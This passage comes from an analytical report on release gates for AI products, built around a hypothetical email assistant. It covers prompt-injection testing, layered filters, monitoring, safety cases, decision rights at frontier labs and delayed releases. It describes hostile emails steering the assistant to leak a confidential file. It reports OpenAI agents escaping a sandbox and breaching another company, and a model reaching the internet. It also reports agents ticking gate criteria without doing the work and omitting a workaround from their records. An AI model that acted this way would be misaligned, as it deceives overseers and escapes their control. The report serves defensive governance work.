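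A better test gives skilled people a full description of the defences and lets them change the attack after each failure. Their attempts are not a random sample, so the formula no longer applies. A result such as "Three testers who knew the design failed after 40 hours each" is evidence of how much work an attack takes, and the company has to judge whether anyone would do that much work to get its documents. These testers may be better than most real attackers. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. However, a criminal who wants the terms of a takeover could still spend a week on an attack.

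A low failure rate on somebody else's benchmark is even weaker evidence. Eslamimehr sent 84 test cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to measure how far they complied with harmful requests, and estimated that compliance was low. Each model got one attempt per case, with no tools, document search or earlier conversation, and no human checked the scoring. Eslamimehr says the result is not an upper bound on the help a model could give in use. The study did not test prompt injection, but a prompt injection test with the same limits would also be weak evidence about the assistant, which has tools, searches documents and faces attackers who get more than one attempt.

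The 840 calls produced 794 responses, and the automated judges successfully scored only 375 of them. Eslamimehr reports all three numbers, and a gate report should do the same, because finding no successes in 375 scored attempts leaves room for a higher true success rate than finding none in 840.

### When protections fail together

Teams often defend a mediocre success rate by pointing to other layers of protection. Suppose one filter on the assistant's incoming mail misses 5% of attacks and another on its outgoing messages also misses 5%. If the filters fail independently, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. Eslamimehr shows that without independence, the two miss rates guarantee only that the pair misses no more attacks than the better filter alone, which here means up to 5%.

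The paper also works out a middle case, in which a shared cause defeats every layer at once with probability at most γ, and the layers otherwise fail independently. The chance that they all miss is then at most γ + (1 − γ) times the product of their separate miss rates. If both of the assistant's filters use the same language model, and 2% of attacks exploit a weakness in it, the bound is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025, or about 2.2%. A third filter built on the same model lowers the bound to about 2.0%, and adding more such filters cannot bring it below 2%.

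Buying another filter of the same kind would therefore add almost no protection, and the makers would do better with one that uses a different model or no model at all. To measure joint failures, testers should also run each attack through all the layers and record which layers it gets past, because two separate reports of 95% detection don't show whether the same emails got past both.

### Why readiness depends on what the product may do

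The NCSC's David C doubts that developers can ever fully prevent prompt injection, and says the best they can hope for is to make attacks less likely or less damaging. He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that holds privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who has none. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models inherently confusable. Some techniques help. Microsoft, for example, found that marking outside text as data makes a successful injection harder. But David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it stops prompt injection.

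David C takes a simple design rule from an exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule supports the earlier design choice to switch off document search while the assistant handles outside mail.

The release decision therefore depends on what a successful attack can do as well as how often attacks succeed. Suppose the assistant obeys 1% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 100. If the assistant can search and send freely, the attacker has roughly a 63% chance of getting the takeover file. If ordinary software has switched off document search and outside sending for that session, the same 63% is the chance that the employee sees a corrupted summary or the assistant drafts a strange reply. The company might reasonably accept the second product and refuse the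 first, even though the model is equally likely to obey a hostile email in both.

Testing a mail-server rule also gives better evidence than testing the model, because the rule behaves the same way each time. Testers can try the forbidden actions one by one, and a single failure is enough to fail the gate. A company can set this strict criterion for the rule and still tolerate some failures by the model.

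Ordinary software also has faults. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a continuous test of isolation barriers, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. The assistant's makers could run a smaller version by regularly repeating their direct test of the mail server's rules.

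### Proof that monitoring and rollback work

If some attacks will get through, how quickly the company notices and stops them becomes a release criterion, and only an exercise can measure that. OpenAI has published some such figures. In July 2026 its agents escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted programs, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

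A replay is a useful but easy test, because engineers expanded the monitoring after this incident. The DNS escape in September is stronger evidence because it was a new event during live training. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. For the last step, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports a control that stops research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. All of these figures are the company's own measurements.

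The slowest step is usually a person's decision. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A team could meet both targets and still leave an attack running for an hour. If the email assistant can send a message every ten seconds, it could send 360 in that time. A cap of 20 messages an hour, enforced by the mail server, would limit the damage more than a somewhat faster alert.

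The assistant's makers can stage their own attack with an invented takeover file. They should do it both at night and during the day, without warning the person on duty, and record when the hostile email arrived, when the alert came, when someone decided to act and when the last message left. To test rollback, they should restore the earlier version in the live system and check that its earlier permissions came back too, because nobody has tested the old version with the new permissions.

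The criterion should also limit false alarms. If the monitor raises 200 alerts a day, the person on duty will stop reading them. But failed attacks still deserve attention, and David C suggests logging refused tool calls because an attacker who is still practising may trigger several before an attack works.

### Checking the work instead of the tick

This evidence usually reaches the gate as a checklist, and reviewers can easily end up checking the ticks instead of the evidence. Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, gives an example from a method for building software with AI agents. The method has eight phases, and the agent can ask to move to the next one, but only a program outside the AI model can allow it.

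In early versions, the agent marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the program read the marks. One phase called for a coverage matrix, a table of the kinds of criticism applied to each part of the design. Moreira found that the matrix was almost entirely absent from the recovered projects, though the agents had marked the criterion as met throughout. The criterion had never required the document to exist, so the agents had passed the gate without circumventing it.

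This is an observation about one tool by its designer, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. Moreira withdrew a wider analysis of 27 older project records because the software behind them had faults and had changed repeatedly. But the same weakness can exist without AI agents, for example in a form with the line "Threat model complete: yes/no".

Moreira proposes two stricter kinds of criterion. An artifact criterion keeps the gate shut until a named file exists and has some substance. A witness criterion is stricter still and requires a separate process to observe that an event took place. For example, the gate opens only when a program that watches test runs has recorded a successful one, not when the agent reports that the tests passed. For the email assistant, the gate could require the threat model itself and take the results of the hostile-email tests directly from the system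 that ran them.

Moreira says that neither kind checks quality. A coverage matrix in the right format would pass even if its contents were wrong, and an agent with access to the files could still write a document with little substance. But doing the work becomes the easiest way to pass the gate, whereas before, the easiest way was to tick a box.

In a later experiment, the witness failed to register passing test results in four of twelve projects. The agents got past it by feeding it output from real runs, and they disclosed this, but it would have accepted invented output too. The written criteria for those four projects correctly recorded that the tests had passed but omitted the workaround, so an auditor who read only the criteria would have concluded that the gate worked in all twelve. Moreira concludes that a gate that blocks finished work will leave agents stuck rather than make them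 honest. At a minimum, the gate should record "no result received" separately from "failed".

Even a genuine pass may not show that a safeguard works. In one of the twelve projects, 62 tests passed while a safety check in the code had no effect, because the condition it looked for could never fail. Mutation testing, in which someone deliberately breaks the code to see whether the tests fail, revealed the fault. The assistant's makers can do the same with the rule that blocks outside addresses. If they remove the rule in the test environment and the release tests still pass, those tests don't show that it works.

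Someone competent still has to examine the product. The operator ran or reviewed the tests in eleven of the twelve projects and approved the other without running anything. Four defects later surfaced in that project.

### Safety cases

A team can collect genuine evidence and still not know whether it shows that the product is safe. A safety case is meant to settle that question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that safety-critical industries have long used them.

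In a short argument for the email assistant, the main claim might be that the product is safe enough for 200 sales staff to use for three months. A supporting claim would be that a hostile email can't make the assistant send a document directly to an outsider, with the mail-server tests as evidence. That claim would depend on a stated assumption that no internal mailing list has an outside member. A sceptical reader could check the lists, and if one included a contractor's private address, the argument would fail and the reader would know which assumption was wrong. A checklist would show two ticked items but not how they are connected.

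Frontier developers could use the same form. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of current systems could argue that a model isn't capable of causing catastrophic harm, using tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence. For much more capable systems, they would have to argue that their safeguards are effective or that the model won't use its abilities to do such harm. Those claims are harder to support than a claim of inability, which testers have to check by trying hard to get the model to succeed. To show that a capable model won't do something, they have to predict its behaviour in situations they haven't seen.

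OpenAI took up the idea on 29 September 2026, when it published initial guidelines for safety cases during frontier training. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend manual review of training data, repeated attacks on the sandboxes, tamper-proof records of agent activity, and an alert that can pause a run automatically. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi's commentary on the plan, also lists operational parts, including written dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of the residual risk.

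The guidelines do not require a finished safety case before training can continue. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. By 18 November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model needed a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release.

The main doubt is whether anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a frontier model. OpenAI concedes that it will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* described the methodology as at an early stage. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has responded to such doubts by saying that nobody should expect high confidence from the safety-case sketches of 2024, whose purpose was to map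 uncertainties and open problems. The sketches are worth writing for that purpose, but they can't also justify proceeding with a dangerous model.

Another objection concerns what the argument leaves out. thezvi worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, and doubts that following everything in OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He still considers full implementation a great improvement on current practice and sees no reason to hold back from it. This seems right for the email assistant too, since an incomplete list of known routes out of the system is much better than no list. The objection is stronger for a model that may find routes its developers have not thought of, because the missing items are then the ones most likely to matter.

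A tidy argument can also make weak experiments look stronger than they are. AISI was unsure how much formal structure AI safety cases need, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results. One such detail is whether a model behaves well in a test because it has recognised the test. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track this and to set thresholds that block a run, which at least makes the weakness part of the safety case.

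Outsiders may be unable to check the evidence. In a later proposal, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and third parties cannot verify them. Anyone relying on such figures would have to trust the developer about whether its model is close enough to the limit to need a safety case.

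## Who decides, and how exceptions are granted

Two weeks before launch, the email assistant meets every release criterion except one. Somebody has to decide whether to launch it, delay it or grant an exception, and the company should have settled who that is long before. This recognised authority to approve, block or overrule a release is called a decision right. A company can give it to the product team, a separate security team, a review board, an executive, or a committee of the board of directors.

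| Decider | What they know | What they gain from launching | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The most about how the assistant works and where the team took shortcuts | Credit, perhaps a bonus, and the end of a long project | Their managers, if anyone tells them about the problem |
| Separate security team | Attacks and defences, but less about customers and the cost of a delay | Little, and it may get the blame for a breach | An executive senior to both teams |
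| Review board | Several specialisms, though mostly from documents that other people wrote | It varies, since a sales director on the board may share the launch target | The executive who set up the board |
| Executive | The business case and a summary of the risk | Revenue, and a promise kept to customers or investors | The chief executive or the board of directors |
| Committee of the board of directors | Whatever management reports to it | Little from any one launch, though directors also answer for the company's results | The full board, if the company's rules allow it |

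The people who know the assistant best usually gain the most from launching it. An engineer on the product team may know that a colleague wrote the mail-server rule in one afternoon, but the directors discussing the launch may see only an amber square on a slide.

A company can split the decision by giving the security team a veto that an executive can overrule only in writing. The executive can still launch if the business case is strong enough, but has to sign for a risk that someone else has described. Without a veto, the security team only gives advice, and the product team can launch without answering it. A company can truthfully report that security staff review every launch whether it requires the security lead's signature before the product goes live or only an email to the lead.

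### Microsoft's final security review

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, which grew out of the company's 2002 halt, includes a final security review. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 14. Stage 9*, from a book on the lifecycle, the central security team performs this review, and a product must pass it before it can ship.

Microsoft's 2012 guidance, *Phase 5*, requires the team to finish earlier checks, such as reviews of its threat models, before the review can start. A security advisor assigned to the project then confirms that the threat models are up to date and validates the results of the security tools. The advisor also rechecks flaws that the team deferred or rejected, which is useful because a team that is behind schedule has a reason to call a flaw minor.

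Microsoft advises teams to schedule the review for four to six weeks before release, and estimates that the review takes between a few days and six weeks. If the assistant's makers started four weeks ahead and the review took six, they would miss their launch date by two weeks. They would do better to estimate how long the review will take before setting the date, and to leave time for repairs.

The review has three main outcomes:

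- The project passes if the team corrects every issue before release, and the advisor certifies that it meets all the requirements.
- It passes with exceptions if the advisor and the team reach an acceptable compromise on requirements the team couldn't meet. The advisor lists the exceptions and certifies the rest. The team has to log whatever it leaves open and correct it in the next release.
- It goes to escalation if they can't agree. The advisor cannot approve the project, and the team cannot release it. The team then either fixes the problem or asks higher management to decide.

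To escalate a dispute, the advisor and the team write a joint report describing the risk and why they disagree. It typically goes to the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security and privacy across the company. Both interests are represented, since the business head probably wants the product released and the security executive will have to explain a breach. But the guidance does not specify who prevails if the two disagree, and a company should settle that before copying the process.

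A team can also fail outright by not following the procedure. Microsoft's examples include missing documents, a false claim that the process doesn't apply to the product, and a claim to have passed when the evidence shows otherwise. These cases always go straight to executives, so the advisor doesn't have to argue about the quality of a review that never took place.

The guidance would cause trouble for an AI product because it bars software from passing with any known vulnerability, even one rated low, but also has teams log unaddressed security issues and fix them in the next release. A strict reader could conclude that exceptions cover only process requirements, such as running a particular tool, while a team in a hurry could conclude that they cover nearly anything. The email assistant will always have some residual risk from prompt injection, so the company has to specify which criteria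 allow exceptions.

The other problem is that Microsoft required the final security review only before the final release, although teams had to meet its privacy requirements before any public release, including alpha and beta versions. A beta version of the assistant would read real mail from strangers, so an attacker could steal the takeover file from a beta user. The assistant's makers need a security gate before it reads any outside user's mail, even in a test version.

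Microsoft traces the final review to a time when it released products every two to three years, and has since adapted it to more frequent changes. New features and material changes now go through a final security and privacy review before release, according to Microsoft's *Security development and operations overview*. For Microsoft's online services, *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment* describes a separate task for each requirement, which both a security manager and a privacy manager must verify is complete. A company using a similar rule should count a supplier's update to a rented model as a material change.

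### What a sound exception contains

An exception is a recorded decision to release a product although it fails a criterion, with a named person accepting the residual risk. Suppose the criterion that the assistant failed was the one on monitoring. In a staged attack at two in the morning, the alert took 50 minutes to reach the person on duty, and the limit was 15. A sound exception could look like this:

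| Part | The assistant's exception |
|---|---|
| Unmet criterion | Alerts must arrive within 15 minutes. They did by day, but took 50 minutes at night |
| Risk owner | The chief operating officer, by name |
| Compensating protection | The mail server refuses everything the assistant sends between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. |
| Expiry date | 30 days after launch. All sending then stops unless the night test has succeeded |
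| Record | The test results, the reasons for launching, the security lead's objection and the signatures |

The exception has to state the actual result, because "night monitoring needs improvement" could describe an alert that came after 16 minutes or one that never came.

The risk owner should be someone who can pay for the repair, can order the product switched off, and will have to answer for the damage. The assistant's product manager should not sign, because that person gains from the launch while the risk is to the finance department's takeover files. Naming a committee is also a mistake, since each member can later say the others were in favour.

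Under Microsoft's procedure, the security advisor grants an exception if the overall risk is tolerable. This keeps the decision away from people with a launch target, but the advisor doesn't run the business that would suffer the loss. Requiring both the advisor and the risk owner to sign would be safer. The advisor would confirm that the description of the risk is accurate, and the risk owner would accept the risk.

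A compensating protection has to address the same danger as the unmet criterion. Blocking the assistant's messages at night does this, because a late alert matters much less if nothing can leave by email, but a training course for employees would not. Testers should also attack the compensating protection before launch, since the company is relying on it.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate for AI systems with several of the same parts. It would state what the system may do, any conditions on its use and an expiry date, and the issuer could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident. Software could check the conditions automatically, which would suit the assistant well because a program can confirm every evening that the mail server has started refusing messages. The proposal is one author's design and comes with no trial results.

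An exception should expire on a calendar date. Microsoft's rule that teams correct exceptions in the next release works only if that release comes soon, and a team under pressure can postpone it. The expiry should also trigger an automatic action, because if the assistant keeps running after its exception expires, the company has in effect dropped the criterion without deciding to.

Timing also affects the decision. Microsoft expects teams to ask for exceptions well before the final review, ideally as early as possible in development. A team that can't meet a criterion three months before launch can still change the design, but with two days left it can only ask for an exception or a delay. Whoever decides then knows the consequences of delaying.

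The risk owner also needs to see every other open exception, because several may depend on the same safeguard. For example, two managers might each approve an exception that relies on employees checking every message before it goes out. Each exception looks reasonable alone, but an employee who carelessly approves one message would defeat the safeguard for both.

### Decision bodies at the frontier developers

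Frontier developers publish frameworks for deciding whether a powerful model is safe enough to train or release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of twelve companies. The arrangements below come from the versions they read. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026.

OpenAI's staff describe their test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews both reports, judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and what risk remains after the protections, and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The group has no veto, and the leadership can also decide without it.

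The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. The framework also allows the board to reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California set out the committee's power to halt a release, which is a much stronger power than the advisory group has. Its value depends on the committee learning of a dispute before the launch, and for that the committee relies largely on reports from the managers whose decision it might reverse.

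Anthropic gave more of the decision to one executive. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the two reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. The board received the reports and approved changes to the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, also received the reports, and Anthropic consulted it on policy changes. Before going ahead with a deployment, Anthropic was to send the trust its decision, the Safeguards Report and any feedback.

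None of this gave the trust a veto over a launch, because it received a report in advance but its approval was not required. Stelling and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. If the officer does both, they have to review their own approvals, and nobody below the board has the job of disagreeing.

Google DeepMind has internal councils, but the framework in the study refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An outsider can't tell from that phrase who sits on these bodies, whether they can block a release, or who can overrule them.

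Some of the clearest arrangements belong to companies that are less well known for their models. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, names a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of the four is responsible for sales. Naver, a South Korean company, leaves the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk management committee. Amazon reports test results above a critical threshold to the executive in charge of developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers, which informs the right people but doesn't by itself settle who decides.

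### How the frameworks score on decision rights

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they took from a risk management scheme based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", score lower than firm ones. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

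Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance is 20%, but a company that matched the best of its peers on each governance criterion would score 75%. The following scores are the most relevant to who decides.

| What the framework should establish | Highest score | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft, 75% | 50% | 25% or less | 25% or less |
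| A committee of managers for risk | G42, 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A protocol for go/no-go decisions | Six companies, 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% or more |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 25% | 50% | 10% or less |
| A risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |
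| Oversight from outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | 75% | 0% | 10% |

Among the study's decision-making criteria, companies did best on go/no-go protocols, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and worst on management committees, where the median score was zero. Oversight from outside the board was even rarer, with ten companies scoring 0%. OpenAI has an advisory group and a board committee but no executive risk officer. Anthropic had a risk officer and an outside trust but no standing committee to advise on risk.

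Stelling and colleagues give good scores for go/no-go protocols and credit the six leading companies with clear criteria, including who makes the decision. But they also conclude that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that the frameworks describe how a decision is normally made and are much vaguer about what happens when the people involved disagree.

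These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with careful habits and a short document would score badly. Another company could score well for commitments it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public description of the model and its tests), despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also don't measure whether a practice is good, so a committee that approved everything could still earn 90%.

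The scores depend heavily on what is measured. Meta scores 21% overall in this study, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind's 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a separate rating that looks beyond the frameworks, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. They all worked at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and G42 has the highest score for a committee of managers. G42 names the committee's members, so readers can check that score against the text, but it would be better if someone else had given it.

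### The evidence against approval boards

Many software researchers think that approval boards do more harm than good. Their best evidence comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who work in software about how they build and release it. Its early results appeared in the book *Accelerate*. *Chapter 7*, a set of reading notes on the book, describes a comparison of organisations by how they approved changes to live software. Some sent every change to a manager or an outside board, and others sent only high-risk changes. The rest relied on peer review, in which a colleague checks the work, or had no approval process.

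The researchers compared these arrangements on how long a change took to go live, how often teams released changes, how quickly they recovered from a failure, and what share of changes failed. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their finding that external approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. The book calls external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". The quoted passage gives only the direction of each correlation, so it doesn't show how much slower these teams were.

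According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, its 2019 report again found that approval by an outside board or senior manager hurt delivery, and found no evidence that a more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes. It also found support for the explanation that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. If the assistant's engineers could release only once a month, they might change 40 things at once, and after a leak they would have to work out which change had caused it.

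Surveys like these can't show that the boards caused the delays. DORA warns that organisations often respond to unstable software by adding approvals. If so, some teams' software was already unstable before they had a board, which would make boards look worse than they are. Still, if external approval prevented a large share of ordinary failures, the two studies would probably have found some sign of it, and neither did.

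Banks provide some evidence about why boards may fail to help. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered. At some firms the board rejected no changes in 2019. These figures are third-hand, taken from sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on system design, which got them from a 2023 post about the bank Swedbank. A high approval rate could mean that the board approves everything automatically, or that teams fix their worst problems before they face it. To tell which, someone would also need to record what teams changed before the meeting.

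DORA recommends peer review during development, with automated tests that catch bad changes early. A second person still has to approve each change, which meets the common legal requirement that nobody controls a process from end to end. But that person understands the code and can answer the same day. Microsoft does something similar between its larger reviews. A colleague and automated tools check each piece of code, and if either finds a problem, it goes back to its author.

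The usual reply is that DORA measured routine changes, while a release gate exists to prevent rare and severe harm. This reply is strong because DORA counted a change as failed only if the team had to step in immediately to repair it. If the assistant sends a takeover file to a stranger and nobody notices for a month, the change that made this possible counts as a success.

Even a leak that the team noticed would hardly change its failure rate. Suppose a team releases 500 changes a year and 5% of them fail, which makes 250 failures in 5,000 changes over ten years. If one of those failures was a disastrous leak that a review board would have prevented, the board would have lowered the failure rate from 5% to 4.98%. No survey could detect that difference, though the company might have paid a great deal to avoid the leak.

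DORA's results therefore can't settle whether boards prevent such leaks. But DORA also points out that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do, and this criticism applies to rare harms at least as much as to routine ones. A board that has never seen the assistant handle a hostile email is unlikely to spot the flaw that leaks the file.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. DORA wants teams to identify high-risk changes early and examine them more closely. It would still have a board weigh in on major business decisions, including whether to launch sooner or take less risk, which is very close to the decision made at a release gate. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar pattern from separate research. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with fewer failures or better availability (the share of time a service works), but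 effective change management correlated strongly with better availability. On this evidence, it is a mistake to send every change to a board.

### What AI coding does to approval

DORA has also studied the AI coding tools that are adding to reviewers' work. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Greater use of AI was associated with more software delivered, a reversal of the previous year's result, but also with more instability, meaning more changes that fail or need unplanned repairs. The instability had not improved since 2024. DORA suggests that teams have learned to work faster with AI but the systems around them can't yet handle the extra speed safely.

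The estimate comes from comparing people's reports about their own work. DORA, quoted in RedMonk (2025), expects that of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report more instability. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in other ways.

DORA's latest report, published in 2026, covers the return that companies get from AI-assisted development. @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese trade article on its findings, describes an early period in which productivity dips and software becomes less stable. The report gives three reasons: people need time to learn the tools, they have to check much more code, and later stages such as testing and change approval become bottlenecks. DORA regards the dip as a normal part of adopting the technology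 and advises companies to budget for it.

If a company's engineers produced twice as many changes and sent them all to the same board, the board would either fall behind or spend half as long on each. But the rise in instability is a reason not to remove checks. The assistant's makers could leave most changes to peer review and automated tests, and send the board only changes to what the assistant can read, whom it can write to and which model it uses.

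They would then have to decide who sorts the changes. An engineer who wants to finish by Friday may think one new sentence in the assistant's standing instructions is a routine edit. It would be safer if a program automatically sent the board every change to the instructions, permissions or model, and if no one could reclassify a change as routine without the security lead's agreement.

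## What happens when the review says no

If the review board refuses the email assistant, the company can delay the launch to fix a particular fault, launch without the functions that worried the board, start with a small group of users, or cancel the product. It can also add an earlier gate for its next product. Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried some version of each of these options with their own models.

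### What each response buys

A delay helps only if somebody knows what to do with the time. Suppose the board refused because the mail server's rule doesn't cover calendar invitations, so a hostile email could make the assistant send a file out in one. Engineers might need two days to correct the rule, testers three days to attack it again in new ways, and the board a day to read the results, so a six-day delay would be enough. But if the board refused because the model obeys one hostile email in a hundred, an extra week would help very little, since nobody knows how to train that fault away completely. The company would do better to change what the assistant is allowed to do.

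A delay should also end when the product passes the test, rather than on a set date. If the company announces a two-week delay and the product still fails on the last day, the board faces the original decision again after customers have already waited two weeks.

Removing functions can keep a launch on schedule. The assistant could launch with only the ability to write drafts, though customers will like it less. Engineers have to delete the sending tool itself, since the model may not follow an instruction not to use it. Someone on the product team will want to restore sending after a good first month, and that change needs its own release gate.

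Staged release limits how many people a failure can hurt, but it produces narrow evidence. If 50 volunteers each receive 40 outside emails a day, the assistant will have read 20,000 of them after ten working days. If none causes a leak, the 3/n rule puts the leak rate for ordinary outside mail below about 0.015%. The trial provides almost no evidence about hostile mail, because the 20,000 emails may not have included any.

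Companies often restrict the first stage to vetted users, which works when the danger comes from the users themselves. For example, vetting can keep criminals from using a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Vetting would not stop an attack on the email assistant, because the attacker is a stranger who can email even a trustworthy user. The assistant's makers should therefore start with users whose mailboxes contain nothing worth stealing.

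Cancelling the assistant ends the risk from it once the company has withdrawn the assistant's logins. Cancelling a release reduces the risk less for a frontier developer, because the unreleased model still exists on the company's computers, where staff can use it and someone could try to steal it.

### A release that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model is a simple example of a short delay. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and run the model on their own machines. On 11 July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would not launch the model the following week as planned. He wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and did not know how long they would take. He also pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out, so it would be unable to roll back the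 release or switch the model off.

OpenAI released the model on 5 August as gpt-oss, about three weeks late. Its researchers also published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for which they retrained the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level of danger in both fields. This was the right test for an open release because outsiders can retrain the model too, and testing only the released version would not have shown what it could do after retraining.

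Outsiders can repeat this work because they have the weights. But Altman didn't say in his post who had asked for the delay or what earlier tests had found, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI changed the model during the extra weeks or only confirmed that it could be released.

### Fewer users and fewer functions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a critic of the company, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. A company that limits a model to vetted users has to secure their logins as carefully as it vets them.

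According to the same post, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead over rivals as a result. If those dates are right, Anthropic kept the model to itself for about two months and restricted access for about two more. That is the longest hold among these cases, but the dates and the estimate of the lost lead both come from Anthropic.

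In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found large advances in coding and hacking over a few days. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), these results and expert assessments led it to conclude on 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities.

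Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that it was above. A release gate should work this way, since a team that must prove danger before stopping a launch will usually run out of time.

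On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and Fortune (2026) described it as the first such model the company planned to release. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the release began on 3 September, when selected customers got access. Four weeks passed between the warning and the launch, but this doesn't show how much later than planned OpenAI released Astra.

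The review also changed what OpenAI released. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers gets the full capabilities, according to a later Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI says that preparing Astra for release required stronger protections against hacking by users and unauthorised actions by the model. A refusal gives less protection than removing the ability would, but users can test it themselves, which they can't do with the internal results that led OpenAI to slow down in August.

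### A release called off

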